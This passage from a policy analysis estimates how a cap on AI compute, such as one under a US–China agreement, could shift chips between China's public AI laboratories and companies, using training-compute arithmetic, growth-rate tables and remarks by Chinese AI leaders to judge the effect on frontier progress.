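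A cap on cluster size would change the comparison between laboratories and companies. 24 Chasa reports that China had 52 AI centres with more than 10,000 chips each in September 2026. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026) reports that the industry ministry wants clusters of up to 100,000 accelerators. A cluster with 100,000 of Huawei's 910C chips would have about 80 EFLOPS. If an agreement limited each site to 16 EFLOPS, a company would have to divide that cluster into at least five, while Peng Cheng could keep Cloud Brain III at its full announced size.

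The laboratories would therefore catch up somewhat without receiving any extra chips. Companies could still own many clusters and use them for inference, so Beijing would not have to choose between research and public services. Beijing would face a harder choice if the agreement allowed larger clusters only at a few monitored sites. A state laboratory could be a natural host for one, but company engineers might do most of the work there.

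A cap on each training run would also reduce the value of a company's larger stock of chips. Luong estimates that Alibaba used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Qwen3-Max. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have forced Alibaba to use a third less compute for that model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's additions to Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro each took less than 10^24 FLOP, so the limit would not have affected them.

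Much would depend on whether inspectors counted the compute used to train an earlier model that a new one builds on. Under a limit of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B would be just legal, at about 4.8 × 10^24. Intern-S1-Pro, which builds on Qwen3, would be legal if inspectors counted only the laboratory's own training, but illegal if they included inherited compute, which brings its total to about 6.4 × 10^24. Counting inherited compute would therefore especially hurt the laboratory that relies most on commercial models.

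If the agreement also limited the number of large runs, Beijing would have to decide who could conduct them. Three permits a year might go to three companies, or to one joint national project and two companies. Owning the most chips would not guarantee a permit, so political support would matter more than it would under a simple limit on each run.

### Tight and loose caps

A cap of 10,000 EFLOPS would have little immediate effect. China's industry ministry aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, Exame reports. That target implies growth of about 37 per cent a year from the September 2026 level, much slower than the previous year's 146 per cent. The laboratories and companies could both expand for several years, limited more by money and chip production than by the cap.

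Under a cap of 5,000 EFLOPS, growth of 37 per cent a year would use up the allowance in about two years. Beijing could give the laboratories part of that growth without taking chips from anyone. Reserving 5 per cent of the allowance for them would provide 250 EFLOPS, nearly ten times their estimated present capacity. Companies would object less to giving up future chips than to switching off existing ones, so a moderately loose cap could produce the largest gain for the laboratories.

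The tight cap in the example, 1,000 EFLOPS, would force China to give up more than 60 per cent of its present capacity. The military, ministries and essential public services would probably make the first claims. Officials would then have little reason to keep every model developer supplied. They might protect three or four companies and the national laboratories while letting smaller start-ups and underused local centres absorb most of the cuts.

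Tighter rationing would not necessarily move compute steadily from laboratories to companies. When officials wanted almost no H200s to enter China in January 2026, they reportedly kept an exception for university research. Even in a severe shortage, granting a small scientific request takes little compute from other users. The laboratories could therefore be safer from cuts than many companies and still have no chance of receiving enough compute to compete with Alibaba.

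### What would change the forecast

The laboratories are most likely to gain a much larger share through an emergency national project. Beijing might start one if an American developer made a sudden military advance, or if a serious cyberattack persuaded China's leaders that they needed a state-controlled model. A reserve of 10 or even 50 per cent would then be more plausible. But a project housed at Peng Cheng would still need company engineers, as PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan did. The laboratory could formally receive the compute while a company's team did most of the training.

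General speeches about concentrated effort would be weak evidence of such a change, because Xi's remarks apply just as well to companies. An order letting the national dispatch platform interrupt commercial jobs would be much stronger evidence, as would a decision to move several companies' leading researchers into one laboratory. Beijing may also have more computing power to allocate by then. It plans a $295 billion national computing grid built mostly with Chinese chips, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*.

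An agreement driven by security concerns could also favour the laboratories. If both governments feared losing control of advanced AI, they might allow the largest training runs only at guarded sites under state supervision. Public laboratories would fit that rule better than commercial clouds that hold customers' data. However, Washington might object to giving China's biggest machines to bodies with suspected military links. It could prefer that companies hold the compute and insist on a low limit for Peng Cheng.

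The understanding on military decisions that Trump and Xi reached in November is not yet a sign of such an agreement. Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A serious discussion of limits on training would be better evidence that the forecast should change.

The laboratories could also gain by moving to Chinese chips that companies did not want. Under export controls, this is an easy way to help them, because an unwanted Ascend card at Peng Cheng takes no computing power from Alibaba. A cap on all accelerators would remove most of that advantage. A hundred EFLOPS of unpopular chips would use a tenth of a 1,000-EFLOPS allowance, and Beijing might prefer to replace them with better ones. The benefit to the laboratories would be clear only if the agreement exempted weaker chips or counted them at less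 than their nominal speed.

Companies are also becoming less reluctant to use Chinese hardware. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own range of chips. Beijing's import restrictions are another explanation, so his remark does not prove that companies prefer domestic chips. But if more developers follow Alibaba and DeepSeek in turning to Chinese chips, the laboratories will have to compete for Ascend cards as well.

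## What would priority for the laboratories do to progress at the frontier?

Reserving a tenth of the national allowance for the four laboratories would probably delay China's best model by only a few weeks if all other users shared the loss. If Beijing protected public services, leaving developers to absorb the whole loss by cutting training and research, the delay could be eight months or more. The laboratories could instead speed up progress by pooling their chips in one large training run with experienced staff, but none of them has recently worked that way. The reservation would hardly affect the world's most advanced models, because American companies make them.

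### How compute turns into a better model

The compute in a single training run is the product of four things:

training compute = peak speed of all the developer's chips × share used for the run × utilisation × time

DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026), a Linux Foundation executive's account of visits to Chinese AI companies. By the usual rule, its pre-training took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer with 20 EFLOPS could complete that run in 54 days using a quarter of its chips at 40 per cent utilisation. If it lost a tenth of its chips and used a quarter of the rest, the run would take 60 days. It could avoid the delay by moving chips from other work to the run.

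Much of the computing that developers do outside their large training runs is for experiments. Before a large run, researchers train many smaller models to compare designs and data. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of released models took a minority of it. A developer that cuts experiments to protect its large run may see no harm in its next model but get a weaker one after that.

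A small loss of compute has a small effect on pre-training. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that rule, 8 per cent less compute raises the error by about 0.4 per cent, and half as much compute raises it by 3.5 per cent. Small differences in this error can still matter for difficult tasks such as long programming jobs.

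The type of chip also matters. Chinese practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's accelerators were about two generations behind the leading international chips, and that adapting models to domestic chips took up engineers' time. Losing an Nvidia H200 would therefore probably hurt a company's training more than losing Huawei Ascend cards with the same total nominal speed.

The transfer could also reduce the useful work China gets from its chips, if the laboratories use them less efficiently than companies do. If companies ran 90 EFLOPS of chips at 40 per cent utilisation and the laboratories ran the same chips at 25 per cent, China would lose 13.5 EFLOPS of useful work. No confirmed figures show whether the laboratories are less efficient, but White thinks the big internet companies have a lasting advantage because they already run power, cooling and networks on a huge scale.

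A skilled team can also make up for having fewer chips. White considers ByteDance one of China's largest data-centre operators but thought its general-purpose language model was worse than the best from DeepSeek, which has about 300 people. The effect of moving compute therefore depends heavily on which team loses it and which gains it.

### Evidence that compute already limits Chinese developers

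In July 2026 a transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread on Chinese social media. DeepSeek did not confirm that it was authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents and said the meeting took place in May (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

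Days after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its second funding round, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). That would be a surprising response if the transcript were a complete forgery, though it doesn't show that every sentence in it is accurate.

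According to the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek had not reached any limit to the benefits of larger models and that a lack of compute prevented it from training them. He thought the world's largest model had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series, and research would need more.

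DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months, according to Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. If these were equivalent to H100s or H200s, DeepSeek had about 20 EFLOPS. An 800-billion-parameter model trained on as many tokens as V4 Pro would need:

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

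At 40 per cent utilisation, DeepSeek's chips would take more than seven months, with none left for experiments or customers. The 50,000 GB300s, at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second each, would take about five weeks. Their combined nominal speed would be 125 EFLOPS, an eighth of the 1,000-EFLOPS allowance in the earlier example.

Liang claimed that differences in compute could explain every difference he saw between China and the United States, including those in talent and model quality. He was speaking to investors whose money would help pay for chips, so he had a reason to emphasise hardware. But he also said that DeepSeek needed more high-quality labelled data, and that time, rather than money or chips, limited how fast it could expand labelling, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026). About half of DeepSeek's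 core researchers were labelling data.

Liang thought exploratory research also needed few chips. Researchers around the world are looking for a way to let models keep learning after training. He called this the next big step and said the work needed ideas more than hardware. A laboratory with a small allocation could therefore make an important discovery, but it would need far more compute to use it in a leading model.

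Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, described a similar shortage at a Beijing summit on 10 January 2026. He said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. He added that OpenAI and others put a great deal of their compute into next-generation research, while his team used most of its own to meet delivery requirements, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

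The moderator asked how likely it was that the leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese. Lin answered 20 per cent and called that very optimistic. Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* gives his estimate as less than 20 per cent. Besides compute, the estimate reflected his view that American investors were more willing to take risks.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful at the same event. He called chip production a major bottleneck but thought a shortage of people willing to try risky new ideas might matter more. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, said the gap with the United States might be widening because American companies keep most of their best models closed.

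Visitors to Chinese companies heard that developers had adapted to the shortage. Graylin and colleagues describe it as "a managed condition rather than a crisis" and report that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which developers used through partners abroad. White also heard that several companies did some of their training in Singapore and elsewhere. He concluded that the shortage had slowed growth in the size of training runs but pushed developers towards more efficient designs.

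White's account of Zhipu shows how hard it is to tell which chips Chinese models depend on. He writes that the company trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, but also that its hardware is about 80 per cent Nvidia and that it uses its Huawei chips mainly for inference. These claims can all be true if GLM-5 was an exception. Zhipu also has a political reason to advertise a model trained without American hardware.

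If a cap counted only chips in mainland China, Beijing could give many of them to the laboratories while companies went on training their best models in foreign data centres. The American rules of November 2026 make training abroad harder, and a cap that also counted chips rented abroad would remove the option.

### Turning lost compute into time

The earlier example assumed an allowance of 1,000 EFLOPS. If the laboratories now hold 2 per cent of the country's compute, other users would keep 980 EFLOPS if everyone were cut by the same proportion, 900 if 10 per cent were reserved for the laboratories and 500 if 50 per cent were reserved. One way to judge these losses is by how long a developer would normally take to grow by the same amount.

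Suppose that the compute used for leading training runs had been growing fivefold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of four to five times a year. The setback is then:

ln(980 ÷ 900) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.053 years, or about three weeks

ln(980 ÷ 500) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.42 years, or about five months

The most important assumption is that China's leading run shrinks in proportion to the total compute left outside the laboratories. Beijing might be able to keep that run the same size by protecting the top companies and making small firms or underused data centres absorb the loss. But cutting off small firms would reduce the chance of another DeepSeek.

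The run could also shrink much more than the total. In the earlier case where the government protected inference, a 10 per cent reserve cut the compute that other developers had for training and research from about 140 EFLOPS to 50. At fivefold growth a year, that would set them back almost eight months.

Training compute in China may also be growing more slowly than fivefold a year. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. V4 Pro used nearly three times as much 16 months later, which is growth of about 2.2 times a year. When growth is slower, the same loss of compute sets a laboratory back by more time.

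Under a cap that held total compute fixed, developers could not recover simply by buying chips. They would have to rely mainly on better algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. This table compares the three rates:

| Compute left for other users | Fivefold growth a year | DeepSeek's recent growth | Better algorithms alone |
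|---|---|---|---|
| 900 EFLOPS instead of 980 | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 500 EFLOPS instead of 980 | 5 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 50 EFLOPS instead of 140, for training and research only | 8 months | 16 months | 12 months |

The last column assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace after the cut. They would probably improve more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for testing new ones. The middle column is especially rough because DeepSeek's growth rate is based on two models and leaves out reinforcement learning.

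Liang said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 20-fold difference converts to a lag of 22 months. If his figures are right, DeepSeek was closer than that, perhaps because its methods are more efficient and it can learn from others' work. The conversion may therefore overstate how much having less compute harms a very capable team.

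All these figures also assume that the laboratories don't use their reserve to train a model better than the companies' models. If they did, China's best model could arrive sooner.

### Why priority could slow China's best model

The laboratories have less recent experience than DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu in training leading models from scratch. If those companies ran short of compute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory would also have weaker models to build on.

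New clusters at the laboratories would probably use domestic chips, since officials have reportedly told state-funded data centres to buy them. Liang's figures imply that a developer needs four Huawei 950 chips to do the work of one GB300, so matching a GB300 cluster would mean connecting and maintaining many more chips. Liang expected the remaining software problems with Huawei's systems to be largely over within a year, however, and saw production capacity as the main difficulty.

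The laboratories also have different goals. Liang said DeepSeek worked only on what it saw as the main route to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level abilities, and left out video generation and 3D. BAAI has put much of its recent effort into models for video and images, while Zhejiang Lab builds models for particular sciences. Giving compute to such projects could be worthwhile but do little to advance the general-purpose models that define the frontier.

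### What studies of Chinese firms suggest

No known study compares how well Chinese public laboratories and companies turn compute into AI models. The closest evidence comes from economists' studies of Chinese firms.

In a 2009 paper, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow used surveys of Chinese factories from 1998 to 2005 to compare how much revenue factories in the same narrow industry earned from the capital and labour they used. Large differences suggest that some factories have too many resources and others too few. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that China's manufacturing productivity would have been 30 to 50 per cent higher if capital and labour had been distributed as efficiently as in the United States. Government favour for state firms was only one of several possible causes of the differences.

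Shang-Jin Wei, Zhuan Xie and Xiaobo Zhang studied innovation more directly in *From "Made in China" to "Innovated in China"* (2017), using data on firms' research spending, subsidies and patents. They found that state-owned firms received more subsidies, but private firms produced more innovation. If compute followed the same pattern, giving public bodies priority would reduce the country's total research output.

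These findings are a reason for caution, but they apply only loosely to the laboratories. The studies cover state-owned enterprises that sell products, and none of the four laboratories is one. Patents also don't cover much of what the laboratories produce, such as open models, shared software and tests that other developers use. And a company may patent an idea mainly to keep competitors from using it.

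Even a large difference in productivity would have a modest effect if the reserve were small. If the laboratories got half as much research out of each chip as companies did, moving 90 EFLOPS to them would waste the equivalent of 45 EFLOPS, or 4.5 per cent of a 1,000-EFLOPS allowance. Under the same assumption, a 50 per cent reserve would waste the equivalent of around 240 EFLOPS.

Studies of this kind are also no reason to favour the largest companies automatically. A government can waste resources on well-connected private firms as easily as on public ones. To get the best model, officials would need to know which teams could do the most with additional chips, and DeepSeek's success suggests that company size is a poor guide to that.

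### The case for one pooled programme

A programme that combined the reserve in one place could train a far larger model than any in the previous sections' comparisons. If it used all 100 EFLOPS for a 90-day run at 40 per cent utilisation, it would complete:

10^20 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 33 times the compute used to pre-train V4 Pro, and it would be enough for the 800-billion-parameter run that Liang said DeepSeek could not afford. But if the four laboratories divided the 100 EFLOPS equally and each used a tenth of its share for its main model, a 90-day run would reach only 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than V4 Pro's pre-training used. Progress at the frontier therefore depends more on whether the laboratories would combine their shares than on the size of the reserve.

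A laboratory could also devote more of its compute to research than a company can, because it has few paying customers to serve. Lin's team used most of its compute for delivery. At the January summit, Tang said the government might help give people like Lin more time for creative work. One way to do this would be a protected research cluster that both company researchers and laboratory staff could use.

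Liang argued for concentration on commercial grounds. He said China had too many companies building the same kind of model, compared with only about three in the United States, and called this somewhat wasteful. He expected the market to shrink to three or four serious competitors, presumably including his own company, but did not suggest moving companies' chips to public laboratories.

Reports differ on whether this consolidation is under way. Graylin and colleagues found far fewer models on display at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2026 than the year before, when there were more than a hundred. But three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry have started competing to build AI models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. Small developers may be leaving while large, well-funded ones enter.

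Duplication happens inside companies too. White heard of two teams at one company that worked on the same problem and refused to share their early results. He also found that every company he visited had built its own software for reinforcement learning. A central programme could avoid some of this duplication, but it would lose the chance of one of several competing teams finding a better method.

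*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes such a programme. In mid-2026 the Chinese government brings AI research under national control. Leading researchers join a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company, and share their methods, data and compute. A huge data centre is built beside a nuclear power station. The group soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the data centre.

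Events have not followed the scenario. White found fierce competition among developers in April 2026 and concluded that the government had not picked winners. The scenario is also weak support for putting the laboratories first, because a company leads its national programme. In the scenario, pooling the chips does not close the gap with the United States, and the programme later relies on a model stolen from an American developer.

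A single programme might lose some advantages of competition. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and White gives several examples of rivals using each other's work. Many developers have adopted GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. DeepSeek used Moonshot's work on the Muon optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Alibaba's Qwen team relies on training software from ByteDance. A national programme with military or political importance would have more reason to keep such methods secret.

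The laboratories' software tools could also make up for some of the compute they took. To offset a fall from 980 to 900 EFLOPS, the tools would need to raise other users' average utilisation from 40 to about 43.6 per cent. But companies are also working on software for Chinese chips, so any improvement would not be due to the laboratories alone. Zhang reports, for example, that DeepSeek has its own programming language to reduce its dependence on Nvidia's software.

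A pooled programme with experienced company researchers seems likely to produce a better model than the best from four separate laboratory programmes. It is much less certain that its model would also beat the best from three or four well-supplied companies. The programme would have more compute for its largest run, but it would depend on one group's choice of design, and a failed run would use up a large part of China's training capacity.

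### The world frontier and scientific research

A delay to China's best model would have little direct effect on the world frontier. If DeepSeek is 15 months behind the American leaders, a three-week delay would widen the gap to slightly less than 16 months. The effect could grow if American developers faced less pressure from Chinese competitors or had fewer Chinese methods to learn from. An agreement that also capped American compute would affect the frontier much more, because the United States would then have to divide an allowance among the companies at the frontier.

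Science could benefit even if China's best model arrived later. White describes Chinese universities, including Tsinghua, as starved of compute and dependent on partnerships with companies. An additional EFLOPS would make little difference to Alibaba but a large one to a university group. Ninety EFLOPS could give ninety groups 1 EFLOPS each, enough for each to match the Shanghai AI Laboratory's added training for Intern-S1 in less than a month.

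The reserve would bring these benefits only if the laboratories shared it widely or used it for science themselves. A laboratory under orders to catch up with American general-purpose models might have no more compute to spare for biology than a company has. Some scientific work also needs more than computing power. One participant in the January summit pointed out that AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had not directly transformed drug development, because researchers still have to run physical experiments.

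### When slower progress is the aim

Governments might agree to a cap because they want frontier AI to advance more slowly. Supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, for example, would welcome a few weeks' delay to China's best model, as well as a shift of chips from general-purpose training to weather forecasting or protein research. The Chinese government would probably see the delay as a drawback unless it shared their concerns or believed that American progress was slowing by at least as much.

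For supporters of a slowdown, a pooled programme would be the most worrying use of a laboratory reserve. It could produce a much larger training run than scattered companies would, even with the country's total compute within the cap. A cap on chips alone would let the Chinese government choose between science and one enormous model, so an agreement intended to slow the frontier would also need to limit the size of individual training runs.
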